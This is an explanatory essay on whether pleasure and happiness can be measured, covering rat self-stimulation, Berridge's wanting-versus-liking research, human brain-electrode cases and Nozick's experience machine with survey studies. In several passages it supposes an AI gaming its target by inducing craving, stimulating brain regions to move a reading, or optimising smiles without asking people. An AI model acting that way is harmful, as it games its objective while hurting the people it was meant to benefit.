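In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner, of McGill University, found that rats with electrodes in their brains returned to the place where they had received a pulse of current. When the rats got a lever that switched the current on, they learned to press it. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps control eating and drinking, pressed it several thousand times an hour. Rats crossed electrified grids to reach the lever and put up with stronger shocks for the current than for food. In one 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing until they were exhausted.

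Olds soon wrote of "pleasure centers in the brain". It was natural to infer that the rats enjoyed the current enormously, since animals work for things they enjoy and these rats preferred it to food. But the pressing shows only that the current made the rats press again. It shows pleasure only if nothing else can have that effect, and there was some reason to doubt this, since animals that worked to switch the current on would often work to switch it off too. In his last publication, from 1977, Olds himself wrote that it was still an open question whether the rewarding sites had anything like pleasure in common (quoted in Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015, *Pleasure systems in the brain*).

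Many of those sites lie along a pathway that carries dopamine, a chemical messenger, to the nucleus accumbens, a small structure near the base of the forebrain. In 1980 the neuroscientist Roy Wise proposed that dopamine turns a sensation into a pleasure. Animals on dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stop working for food, much as they do when the food stops coming, and he inferred that the food no longer gave them pleasure. If Wise had been right, an AI could measure pleasure by measuring dopamine.

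### How Berridge separated wanting from liking

Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, believed Wise's theory until his own experiments contradicted it. Berridge (2018) recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues had assumed wanting a reward and liking it were two aspects of the same thing.

To test the theory, they needed a measure of pleasure other than how hard an animal would work, so they used facial reactions to taste. A newborn who tastes something sweet relaxes her face and licks her lips, while a bitter taste makes her gape and shake her head. Rats react similarly, sticking out their tongues rhythmically at sugar and gaping at bitter things. An experimenter can run the liquid straight into a rat's mouth through a tube, so the reaction doesn't depend on whether the rat wanted the sugar enough to go and get it.

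The researchers first gave rats dopamine-blocking drugs. On Wise's theory, the rats should have made fewer liking faces at sugar, but they made as many as before. The researchers then destroyed nearly all of the rats' dopamine cells, leaving about 1% of the normal amount of dopamine. These rats no longer showed any desire to eat, yet they made completely normal faces when they tasted sugar.

Berridge and Elliot Valenstein did the opposite experiment in 1991. They switched on electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, where rats will press a lever to receive current. The current made the rats eager to eat but did not increase their facial expressions of liking for the food. Olds had thought of such electrodes as sources of pleasure, but these made food more attractive without making it taste better.

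This doesn't quite prove that the electrodes gave no pleasure. The current might have felt good in a way that had nothing to do with the food, and the rats' reactions to a taste would not have shown that.

People can say what they feel, so studies of people help fill this gap. Berridge reports that from about 2000, researchers found that lowering people's dopamine reduced how much they said they wanted more of a drug or food, but not how much they said they liked it. Raising dopamine with the medicine L-dopa did not increase people's ratings of pleasure. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, still rate sweet tastes as pleasant as ever.

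Some newer drugs for Parkinson's disease act directly on dopamine receptors, and at least 15% of patients who take them develop compulsions. They start gambling, shopping or looking at pornography in a way they never did before, and usually stop when the doctor lowers the dose. They do not typically report intense pleasure from any of it. By the mid-1990s Wise himself had said he no longer believed pleasure was proportional to dopamine.

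Cocaine is a problem for Berridge's view because it raises dopamine and people find it very pleasant. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest two explanations. Cocaine also makes the brain release its own opioids, chemicals similar to morphine, and these may cause the pleasure. Or people may mistake a surge of wanting for pleasure, because everything around them suddenly seems attractive. The second explanation makes the theory harder to test, since a defender could dismiss any report of pleasure that counts against it as a report of wanting. But if that explanation is sometimes right, a person could sincerely tell the AI that she felt wonderful when she was mostly feeling a surge of wanting.

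### The hotspots

Berridge's laboratory searched for what produces liking, if not dopamine, by injecting tiny amounts of drugs at precise points in rats' brains and counting the faces the rats made at sugar. In a few small areas, which the researchers call hedonic hotspots, an opioid drug can double the number of liking faces. Each hotspot is about one cubic millimetre in rats and might be about one cubic centimetre in humans, if hotspots grow in proportion to the brain.

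The hotspot in the nucleus accumbens takes up only about a tenth of that structure. Further back is a "coldspot", where the same opioid halves the number of liking faces rats make, even though it increases their desire to eat as much as it does in the hotspot. Dopamine in the hotspot increases wanting without changing liking. So a detector that responded to any activity in the accumbens would not distinguish between a rat enjoying its food more, enjoying it less, and merely wanting more of it.

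Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, found a new hotspot in an area that lies next to the accumbens and receives signals about smells. They gave rats weak sugar water over one minute, filmed them from below and scored their faces frame by frame. In 13 rats, injecting any of three drugs into the hotspot raised the number of liking faces to between 173% and 198% of the number after a dummy injection. When the researchers injected the same drugs further to the side in 12 other rats, the opioid reduced liking faces to 61% of the usual number, and the other two drugs made no clear difference.

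None of the three drugs produced a liking face before the sugar arrived. Judging by the faces, the drugs amplified the pleasure the rats got from the taste but did not create pleasure without it. If human hotspots work the same way, an AI that stimulated them in someone with nothing to enjoy might produce little pleasure. Nobody knows whether human hotspots do work this way, and Murata and Berridge tried only one dose of each drug.

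Berridge describes the brain's wanting circuits as large and robust, and its liking circuits as small and fragile. Wanting will therefore probably be much easier to produce than liking, so an AI told to maximise activity in "reward regions" could meet its target by making people crave things intensely without enjoying them any more than before.

### What scans of people pick up

Almost all the evidence about what causes pleasure in the brain comes from animals, because researchers can't ethically inject drugs into healthy people's brains. In people, they mostly look for brain activity that correlates with pleasure. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015) lists many regions with such activity, including the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala, the brainstem and parts of the cortex.

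The best candidate for a brain region that tracks pleasure is a small part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Researchers have tested it by feeding people one food until they tire of it. The food tastes as sweet as before but is less pleasant, and activity in the region falls along with the pleasure, so the region doesn't simply register sweetness. Researchers have also linked it to the pleasures of orgasm, drugs and music.

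Yet people don't seem to need the orbitofrontal cortex to enjoy things. Berridge and Kringelbach describe a patient who had lost most of it, along with several other areas linked to pleasure in brain scans. While playing games with the researchers, the patient spoke of "a strong feeling of happiness". They also mention children born with almost no cortex, who smile when people talk to them and giggle when people play with them. An AI that identified happiness with activity in the orbitofrontal cortex would conclude that none of these people were happy.

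An AI that looked only for extra activity in pleasure regions might also miss people who feel better because some brain activity has decreased. The neurologist Helen Mayberg treats severe depression by stimulating a small region called area 25, which is overactive in depressed people and becomes less active when treatment works. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a 2018 book by Lone Frank, describes Mayberg's first patient, treated in 2003. When the current came on, the woman felt a sudden great calm, which she compared to seeing the first green shoots after a long winter. The feeling went away when the current stopped. Mayberg says she brings patients from minus 10 to 0 and the rest is up to them. It is debatable whether someone at 0 is happy, but the change is an enormous gain for the patient.

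### Calibrating the brain sign

Researchers found the pleasure hotspots in rats by watching the animals' faces, and the human regions by asking people how pleasant things were. Brain activity has therefore been calibrated as a sign of pleasure against facial expressions and reports, and nobody has validated it independently of both.

This matters most when the man with the electrode lies still and says nothing. Brain activity linked to pleasure usually comes with smiles or reports, but here it comes with neither.

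Some scientists think that even the calibration in animals fails. Joseph LeDoux, known for his work on fear in rats, now argues that an emotion is always a conscious feeling and that what people say is the best evidence of it. On his view, a rat may feel nothing when its face reacts to the taste of sugar. Berridge partly guards against this objection by writing "liking" in quotation marks for the reaction he can measure and without them for the feeling.

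He also thinks LeDoux applies a double standard, because people can't be certain what others feel either, yet they accept one another's reports. His best argument is that he used rats' faces to separate wanting from liking about ten years before studies of people's ratings supported the same conclusion. That would have been a remarkable coincidence if the faces had nothing to do with pleasure. The argument suggests that faces and reports track the same process, though it doesn't show that rats feel anything.

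Researchers might also come to trust a brain measure independently of the reports used to calibrate it, as people came to trust thermometers independently of their own sensations. They did so partly because thermometers agreed with each other and with events that don't depend on anyone's sensations, such as water freezing. Pleasure research has some early evidence of this kind. In 2023 Philip Kragel and colleagues published a pattern of brain activity that software had learned to associate with pleasure. The pattern also appeared when other people tasted pleasant things or found something funny, and naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, weakened it. The naloxone result connects the human scans with the rats' hotspots through chemistry, without relying on more reports.

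That is still far from a direct measure of pleasure. In *Laughter as a Subject and a Tool for Interdisciplinary Investigations*, Sugano, Costa and colleagues (2025) point out that movement disrupts functional MRI, the usual kind of brain scan, so badly that researchers can't use it to study people while they laugh. They recommend a light-based method that tolerates movement. The evidence in 2026 that the newest hotspot matters in humans was a correlation between activity in the same area and how pleasant people say an odour is, so decoding pleasure from the brain still depends on people's own ratings.

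A calibrated measure can still be useful when smiles and reports are missing. *Can they Feel?* discusses whether patients who are aware but cannot communicate can experience pleasure. If such a patient's pleasure circuits respond to music as other people's do, it seems reasonable to think she may be enjoying it, since nobody has interfered with how the music affects her brain.

If an AI uses an electrode to stimulate a brain region that codes pleasure but doesn't cause it, it may change the reading without changing how the person feels, just as holding a match under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. If it stimulates a region that causes pleasure, the person may really feel it. So the AI has to know which regions cause pleasure in humans, which is what researchers know least about.

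### Electrodes in people

Doctors have put electrodes into people's brains for decades, usually to treat an illness, and some of these patients have described the results.

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, was among the first to let patients stimulate their own brains. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he described two patients and concluded that people will stimulate some parts of their brains very often for reasons other than pleasure. One of them kept pressing a button that left him frustrated, because it seemed to bring him close to recalling a memory. An observer who saw a rat behave the same way might easily conclude that it was enjoying itself.

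Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old gay man called B-19, who had epilepsy and had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) recounts how, in 1972, Heath used the man's electrodes to test whether pleasurable stimulation would lead him to have sex with a female prostitute. He did have sex with her, and the experiment is now infamous as an attempt at conversion therapy. B-19 reported pleasure, alertness and warmth. He protested whenever Heath's team took away the self-stimulation device, and pleaded to press its button a few more times.

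Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that most so-called pleasure electrodes, in animals or humans, caused much pleasure, though people often cite B-19 as proof that an electrode can produce bliss. In Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, researchers say that stimulating these sites may only cause craving. B-19's pleading fits that interpretation well, but his report of pleasure fits it less well unless he mistook wanting for pleasure, which no one can now check.

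A later case is better documented. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Her doctors had implanted it to relieve chronic pain, but it also gave her erotic sensations. These were strongest when she ran the stimulator continuously at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full power, but the stimulation never brought her to orgasm.

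She came to stimulate herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to make it stronger. She kept using it even though it sometimes disturbed her heart rhythm. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, then demanded it back soon after. In the last two years covered by the report, she also had frequent anxiety attacks and long periods of almost complete inactivity.

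Portenoy's team also scanned her brain and found that stimulation increased the use of glucose, the brain's fuel, in both thalami and both hemispheres. This shows how widely a single electrode can affect the brain, but an AI couldn't tell from the scans how much of the effect was pleasure and how much was compulsion.

The case most favourable to wireheading is much less alarming. "How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 paper by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, discusses it, and Nautilus gives the details. A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. When his stimulator needed a new battery, Synofzik tried different settings and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10 at each one.

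At 1 volt the man rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 2 volts the ratings were 3 and 6. At 4 volts he rated his happiness at 10 and said his anxiety had gone. He broke into a huge smile and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts he called it "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. The two men agreed on 3 volts, which left both his happiness and his anxiety at roughly normal levels.

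The next day, before going home, the man asked for a higher setting. He said he felt fine but wanted to be a little happier in the weeks to come. Synofzik refused, and the man gave in. After a while he stopped coming to his check-ups.

### Laughter with and without mirth

Electrodes can also produce a happy expression, sometimes with the feeling and sometimes without it. Sugano and colleagues review the evidence, most of it from patients who already had electrodes for medical reasons. Stimulating the accumbens or certain parts of the temporal lobe can make people laugh and feel joyful, while stimulating areas that prepare movement can make them laugh without finding anything funny. In one group of people with epilepsy, stimulating part of the cingulate cortex, a strip near the middle of the brain, also produced laughter, and about half of them said they felt joy as well.

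The effect of stimulation can vary even within one bundle of nerve fibres. *Revisiting Hemispheric Asymmetry in Mood Regulation* describes a surgical case in which stimulating the cingulum on the right side of the brain caused smiling and laughter without amusement. Stimulation further forward on the left side caused smiling and laughter with positive emotion. The patients' own accounts showed which laughter was accompanied by feeling.

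Some doctors face a small version of the AI's problem when they adjust electrodes for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They may treat a smile or a lift in mood as a hint that they have found a good setting. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* (2023) warns that nobody knows how well these effects predict a patient's recovery, and that the current may be affecting the facial muscles directly. In about two-thirds of cases, an electrode contact has no noticeable effect on mood or smiling, so the doctor gets no hint. Doctors can at least ask the patient, which an AI rewarded for smiles would have no reason to do.

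### Three states that people call wireheading

People use "wireheading" for at least three states that an AI could produce in this way. The table shows which signs are likely to be present in each.

| State | Smile | Report of happiness | Pleasure-related brain activity | Nearest real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driven wanting with little pleasure | Usually no | Usually no, unless the person mistakes wanting for pleasure | Little or none, though wanting circuits are active | A Parkinson's patient who gambles compulsively on his medication |
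| Pleasure that the person does not report or endorse | Possibly | No, or "it feels good, but take it away" | Yes | The woman with the thalamic electrode, when she begged others to limit her access |
| Full pleasure that the person reports and endorses | Yes | Yes | Presumably yes | The German patient at 4 volts |

Driven wanting is the easiest case to judge. If the brain sign means activity that goes with pleasure, a person in this state may have none of the three signs, and there is little reason to call him happy. But the AI might use a cruder detector that responds to dopamine or to general activity in the reward regions, and it would then wrongly treat him as a split case or even a success. He would also go back to the button whenever he could, so an AI that judged happiness by what people choose would make the same mistake as the early readers of Olds's experiments.

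Pleasure that a person doesn't report is harder to find in real life. Berridge thinks affect can be unconscious, and cites an experiment in which people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their ratings of their own mood did not change. But thirsty people poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and were willing to pay more for it, after happy faces than after neutral ones. After angry faces they did the opposite. This seems to be better evidence of unnoticed wanting than of unnoticed pleasure, and Berridge himself attributes the result to a change in how much people wanted the drink. An electrode that gives someone great pleasure while she sincerely says she feels nothing is so far only a thought experiment.

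People sometimes report pleasure that they don't endorse. The woman with the thalamic electrode knew that the stimulation was pleasurable, but at times she wanted someone to take the device away from her. If the AI had asked, she would presumably have said that the stimulation felt good, but she might well have said that she wasn't happy. Both answers could be sincere, so the AI would have to decide which one counts as her report. Her demands to have the device back wouldn't settle this, because intense wanting alone would lead a person to make them.

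The German patient's smile, report and brain activity probably agreed. At 4 volts he smiled, gave his happiness the highest possible score and said that his anxiety had gone. Nobody seems to have scanned his brain at the time, but the electrode was in a region that contains a hotspot in rats, so his pleasure circuits were probably active.

He asked for the higher setting the following day, at 3 volts, when his mood was about normal and he had tried both settings. This suggests that he didn't endorse the feeling only because the current had affected his judgement. But 3 volts in the accumbens might have been enough to make him want more current, whatever he thought of it on reflection, and neither his scores nor his smile could rule that out.

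Synofzik had different reasons for refusing. He told the man that permanent rapture might not be healthy, and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall so that they can enjoy good events. In their paper, he and his co-authors found no convincing objection in principle to using electrodes to make healthy people happier. They objected to the lack of evidence that it would benefit anyone, the risk of serious harm and the cost. None of these reasons implies that the man was not really happy at 4 volts.

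## The experience machine, where every sign agrees

The German patient knew that his good mood came from an electrode. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a device whose users would not know they were using it. Neuropsychologists stimulate a woman's brain so that she feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank. She chooses her experiences in advance, but once inside she believes they are really happening. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

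Suppose the woman chooses the life of a successful novelist. If someone could ask her in the tank how she was, she would say she was very happy, and mean it. Her brain activity would presumably match that of a happy novelist, since the machine works by producing it. She would smile too, unless the machine kept her face still. So she belongs in the top row of the table of eight combinations, with the woman laughing at dinner with old friends.

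She differs from that woman in a fourth feature, whether her beliefs about her own life are true. She falsely believes that she has written a novel and that people love it. In the ordinary cases the AI learned from, happy people were right about such things. The child who was pleased with her present, for example, really had a present. The AI therefore couldn't learn from those cases whether false beliefs make a difference to happiness.

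Adding this feature doubles the table to 16 rows. The AI still has labels for only two of them, both with true beliefs, so the number of concepts of happiness that fit the labels rises from 64 to 2^14, or 16,384.

The AI also can't detect the fourth feature by examining the woman, because her face, words and brain would be the same if the novel existed. It has to compare what she believes with the world outside the tank. An AI that asked people for help only when the signs disagreed would never ask about her, and any rule based only on the signs would rank her with the happiest ordinary people.

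### What Nozick thinks the machine leaves out

Nozick expects most readers to refuse, and he suggests three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. Finally, the machine confines its users to a world that other people made up.

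Nozick then imagines two more machines to supply what the experience machine lacks. A "transformation machine" could first make the user brave and kind, and a "result machine" could bring about in the real world whatever she would have achieved herself. He thinks something would still be missing, because the machines would be living people's lives for them.

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick adds an example without the machine. A man is proud of his art, but the critics and his friends only pretend to admire it. His wife has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out. Few parents would want this life for a child, however pleasant it felt. Nozick's explanation is that the man wants to be loved, not merely to think he is, and that he takes pleasure in his family because he thinks they love him.

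Nozick also says that people value a connection with reality, and that having true beliefs is not enough. If the AI told the woman in the tank where she was, and she didn't mind and carried on, her beliefs about her life would now be true, but she still wouldn't have written a novel. Telling her would restore the fourth feature, but most of Nozick's objection would still apply.

### The argument against hedonism

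Nozick's argument against the hedonists, who equate well-being with pleasant experience, can be put like this:

1. If hedonism is true, then a person who would get more pleasure in the machine has no reason, as far as her own good is concerned, to stay out of it.
2. She would get more pleasure in the machine.
3. She does have a reason, as far as her own good is concerned, to stay out.
4. Therefore, hedonism is false.

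The conclusion follows from the premises, and for decades many philosophers thought the argument settled the matter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, one researcher found 28 scholars who had written that the thought experiment refutes hedonism or similar views. But since about 2010, critics have paid more attention to why people refuse to plug in.

One reason is duty to others, which is why the first premise has to mention the person's own good. A hedonist can accept that a mother should stay out of the machine to look after her children, since hedonism is a theory about what is good for her, not about what she owes them. Nozick tries to exclude such reasons by supposing that everyone else can plug in too. But people don't always follow the instructions. When the philosopher Löhr asked other philosophers about the machine, those who refused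 gave reasons like "I cannot ignore my husband and son," which don't count against hedonism.

The second premise fails if the machine wouldn't work. Nozick stipulates that it does, but people resist this as well. Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). Sixty-six of them, or 84%, preferred reality, but about a third of those 66 gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, such as a worry that the machine might malfunction. If we leave those students out, roughly 44 of the remaining 57 still refused, so disbelief doesn't explain most of the refusals. (This takes people's stated reasons at face value, and Weijers warns that they may not be the real ones.)

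Philosophers also have trouble imagining the machine as Nozick described it. Ben Bramble argued in 2016 that artificial intelligence was too primitive to give people the pleasures of love and friendship, although Nozick's machine provides them by definition. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* gives evidence against the idea that philosophical training protects people from such mistakes. Löhr found failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did.

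Another objection to the second premise is that the person who enjoys the pleasure might not be the person who plugged in. Christopher Belshaw points out that an ordinary man who suddenly rivalled Proust as a novelist would find it odd. To stop him noticing, the machine would have to alter his memories and perhaps much of his personality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the thought experiment assumes that he survives. That is a fair reply on Nozick's behalf, but an AI that was really building the machine couldn't assume that he would survive.

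The third premise is the controversial one, and the main evidence for it is that most people refuse to plug in. This doesn't prove it, since people can value things that aren't good for them. The better argument is that most people value reality for its own sake, and the best explanation for this is that reality really is valuable. Critics reply that the refusals are better explained by people's dislike of giving up the life they already have.

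### Attachment to a familiar life

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes experiments in which students filled in a survey, received either a mug or a chocolate bar, and could then swap it for the other at no cost. Because the gifts were assigned at random, about half the students should have wanted to swap, but only about 10% did.

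If people treat their lives as these students treated their mugs, they will refuse the machine even if they don't care about reality. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave it for their real lives. He told one group that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum security prison, told another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and told a third nothing about their real lives.

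The table compares his results with those of later surveys.

| The choice | People asked | In favour of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 79 students | 16% |
| Stay in, if the real life is in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Stay in, if the real life is in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Stay in, with no description of the real life | 24 students | 46% |
| Advise a stranger who has already spent half his life in the machine | About 80 students | 55% |
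| Advise the same stranger, if he would be equally happy in reality | 81 online workers | 10% |
| Enter, if family and friends are in reality | 140 online workers | 42% |
| Enter, if family and friends are in machines of their own | 101 online workers | 68% |

People often quote the prison result, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, without mentioning the prison, that only 13% chose reality. But people would prefer a pleasant life to a maximum security prison even without a bias, so the other two groups are more informative. They split about evenly, which is far from the 16% who would enter Nozick's machine. With only 24 people in a group, though, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 70%.

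De Brigard's reversal doesn't remove the bias either. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) points out that the familiar life is now the one in the machine, so any bias favours staying there. If the bias pushes people towards reality in Nozick's version and towards the machine in De Brigard's, the unbiased share choosing the machine is probably more than 16% but not much more than half. On that estimate, many people would still choose reality. De Brigard remains sceptical, and *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another possible reason for refusing the machine.

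Weijers tried to remove the bias entirely. He asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now settle in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. Neither life is the status quo for Boris, and the students are not choosing for themselves. About 55% said he should choose the machine.

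*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) attributes only 12 of the roughly 40 percentage points between 16% and 55% to status quo bias. Another 12 came from choosing for a stranger, and 16 from rewording the scenario to remove distractions.

### Real people or reality

People who want to keep their present lives may not be biased. Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's students would lose their friends and families if they left the machine, and that it is rational to hold on to people one loves. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, takes this explanation seriously and says it also fits his own results.

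He tested the importance of relationships with the two surveys in the last rows of the table. In both, the machine offered a much more enjoyable life, including time with improved copies of the person's family and friends. In one survey, the real family and friends were still outside, and 42% of respondents said the person should enter. In the other, everyone the person knew had already entered separate machines and could never be reached again, and 68% said the person should enter. Weijers concludes that we care more about people than about reality.

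This may not help the hedonist, who can explain the 68% by saying that a world without one's family is lonely, so more people want to leave it. But loneliness doesn't explain why 58% refused the machine in the first survey, when it offered more pleasure and company that would have seemed just as real. Many of them apparently wanted their actual families rather than the experience of having them, which is very close to what Nozick said about the deceived man. Some may also have refused for their families' sake, although Weijers told them to ignore that.

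Rowland defends the third premise differently. The premise is only that there is some reason to stay out of the machine, and other reasons may outweigh it. Someone who sends Boris in may still think that reality is good for him, but less good than a great deal of extra pleasure. So Rowland changed the story to make Boris equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people then chose the real life for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

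Rowland's survey didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good. Only one of the 73 wrote in their explanation that it made no difference, though, so this probably didn't distort the result much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a stronger objection. Nobody can be certain that hedonism is true, so even someone who is nearly convinced of it should choose reality if they would be just as happy there, just in case. But most of Rowland's participants wrote that reality matters in itself, which is not how people explain a precaution. The surveys suggest that Nozick's original scenario exaggerates how much people value reality, but that many people do value it.

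### Pills and pure pleasure

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the experience machine with something more familiar, a pill. In their 2018 study, 29% of participants said they would enter the machine, but 53% would take an experience pill, which gives pleasant feelings without cutting people off from the world. 89% would take a pill that improves their general functioning.

The first pill changes how people feel but not what they believe about their lives. Someone who takes it after losing his job still knows he lost it, but feels wonderful anyway. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is a different choice from Nozick's, since it sets pleasure against feelings that suit one's situation, not against reality. That seems right, but it also makes the result useful here, because it suggests that some people object to the false beliefs the machine creates and not to artificial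 pleasure itself. Pills are also less frightening than electrodes, so the false beliefs may explain only part of the difference in people's answers. The second pill's popularity fits Nozick's remark that people want to do things themselves, since the pill helps them do so.

In 2021 Kelly Inglis described a device closer to what a badly designed AI might build. It gives every sentient being a constant high like that of heroin, with no simulated world, novels or friends. She asked people at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve, and 5.3% said yes. Their answers are weak evidence about what is good for a person, because the question invites moral judgements about what should happen to everyone, and some people may have imagined that the high would become boring. The answers are stronger evidence that most people wouldn't want an AI to create such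 a future.

### Choosing the machine and being happy in it

Participants in all these experiments said what they would choose, what someone else should choose or what future would be good, but nobody asked them whether a person in the machine is happy. Other researchers have asked that sort of question about a deceived man, and according to *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, the answers depended largely on his own state of mind.

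People can refuse something without doubting that it would make them happy. A widow might refuse a drug that would keep her cheerful through her husband's funeral because she knows it would work. Someone can likewise turn down the machine because she wants to write a real novel, even though she expects to feel happier inside it.

Nozick's argument relies on people in the machine feeling happy. If they felt wretched, a hedonist could easily explain why nobody wants to go in. Under the second premise, they would have more pleasure than they have now, which rules out this explanation. Nozick concludes that "there is more to life than feeling happy." He accepts that the machine would produce happy feelings, but objects to the goal of producing them.

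People's refusals to enter the machine don't show that the woman in the tank isn't really happy, since they make just as much sense if people want something besides happiness. Someone who thinks she isn't happy, because happiness requires being right about one's life, would need a separate argument.

Whether the woman in the tank is happy also depends on which kind of happiness we mean. She clearly has positive affect, because she feels good, and the falsity of her beliefs doesn't change that while she holds them. It is less clear whether she has life satisfaction, because the life she is satisfied with, in which she is a famous novelist, isn't the one she has. If she learned the truth, she might say that she had never been satisfied with her actual life, because she had never had a chance to judge it.

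The surveys show that choosing the machine is different from being happy in it. People who had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept Weijers's machine, though he had looked at many traits and had not yet corrected for chance findings. If the pattern is real, it may simply mean that people want to escape a life that is going badly. De Brigard's students imagined the same life in the machine, but 13% wanted to leave it when the alternative was a prison and 50% when it was Monaco.

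Weijers's two surveys are an even clearer example. The share of people who wanted to join those in the machine rose from 42% to 68% when the real families left. An AI that used this share to measure the happiness of those inside would record a rise, although nothing inside the tank had changed.

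## What people ordinarily count as happiness

Some researchers have tested philosophers' theories of happiness by describing people in short stories and asking readers whether those people are happy. An AI can't work out whom to count as happy from surveys about who would enter the experience machine.

### Four theories of happiness

Four theories come up most often. Each gives a condition that a person meets if she is happy over some period, and fails to meet if she isn't:

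- Hedonism: her experience is more pleasant than unpleasant.
- The emotional state view, which Haybron defends: her emotional condition as a whole is positive. Persistent, pervasive and profound moods and emotions count, but passing pleasures don't.
- Life satisfaction views: she is satisfied with her life.
- The hybrid theory, which L. W. Sumner proposed in 1996: she feels good rather than bad most of the time, and she is also satisfied with her life.

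Hedonism in this list is a theory about happiness, not the theory about well-being that Nozick attacked. *Not More than a Feeling* (Reuter, Messerli and Barlassina, 2022) lists Nozick among the defenders of life satisfaction views.

Hedonism and Haybron's emotional state view both treat happiness as a matter of affect, but they can disagree about a woman who has been anxious for months and is now enjoying an excellent lunch. For a hedonist, the pleasure of the lunch counts towards her happiness. For Haybron, it matters whether she is still anxious underneath. He also thinks that being easily made anxious is part of a person's present unhappiness, even when she feels no anxiety. Hedonists reject this because they think happiness consists only of what a person experiences.

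The next table applies the theories to the eight people in the table of combinations. The theories are mostly about longer periods, but the examples describe moments, so the table covers only whether each person is happy at the time. "Open" means the example doesn't contain enough information to decide.

| Person | Hedonism | Emotional state view | Life satisfaction view | Hybrid theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
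| Woman laughing at dinner | Happy | Open | Open | Open |
| Bored host | Not happy | Open | Open | Not happy |
| Laughing widow | Happy, if the pleasure outweighs her grief | Probably not happy | Not happy, if she is judging her life | Not happy, if she is judging her life |
| Miserable waiter | Not happy | Probably not happy | Open | Not happy |
| Man with a paralysed face at a concert | Happy | Open | Open | Open |
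| Patient in low spirits | Not happy | Not happy | Open | Not happy |
| Man with the electrode | Happy, if the current gives him pleasure | Open | Open | Open |
| Man alone after bad news | Not happy | Open | Open | Not happy |

Life satisfaction views settle almost none of these examples, because hardly anyone in them says anything about their life as a whole. The waiter may hate his job and still think his life is going well. The man with the electrode may have been content with his life before the current came on, and if he still is, he is happy on these views whatever the current does to him. The hybrid theory rules out people who feel bad, but it can't be used to count anyone as happy unless we know what they think of their life.

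Hedonism gives an unconditional answer for six of the eight people, more than any other theory, but this is because the examples mention feelings as well as signs. The host is bored, the waiter is miserable and the man at the concert is enjoying himself. If an AI knew only that someone was smiling, denied being happy and had active pleasure regions, that person could be either the widow or a teenager who is enjoying a family holiday and refuses to admit it. None of the four theories would settle which, because they all define happiness by a state of mind and none gives a way to recognise that state from outside.

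### The physicist who enjoyed failing

Reuter and his colleagues wanted to know which theory of happiness fits the way people use the word. They wrote stories about a theoretical physicist called John, who spends four years trying to prove hypotheses about space and time. In one story he gets nowhere and is dissatisfied with his life, but he enjoys the work and feels good almost every day. In another he is satisfied with his life but feels bad most of the time. In two control stories, his feelings and his satisfaction agree.

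Each of 241 people read one story and rated whether John had been happy during the four years, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("absolutely"), with 4 meaning "in between". On average, readers rated John above 4 when he felt good but was dissatisfied, and below 4 when he felt bad but was satisfied. Life satisfaction views predict the opposite in both cases. The hybrid theory correctly predicts the low rating in the second case but wrongly implies that John isn't happy in the first.

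In a second study, 402 people read one of the two conflicting stories. On average, they rated John's happiness at 5.14 when he felt good but was dissatisfied, and at 3.23 when he felt bad but was satisfied. Reuter and colleagues conclude that feeling good most of the time is necessary and sufficient for people to call someone happy.

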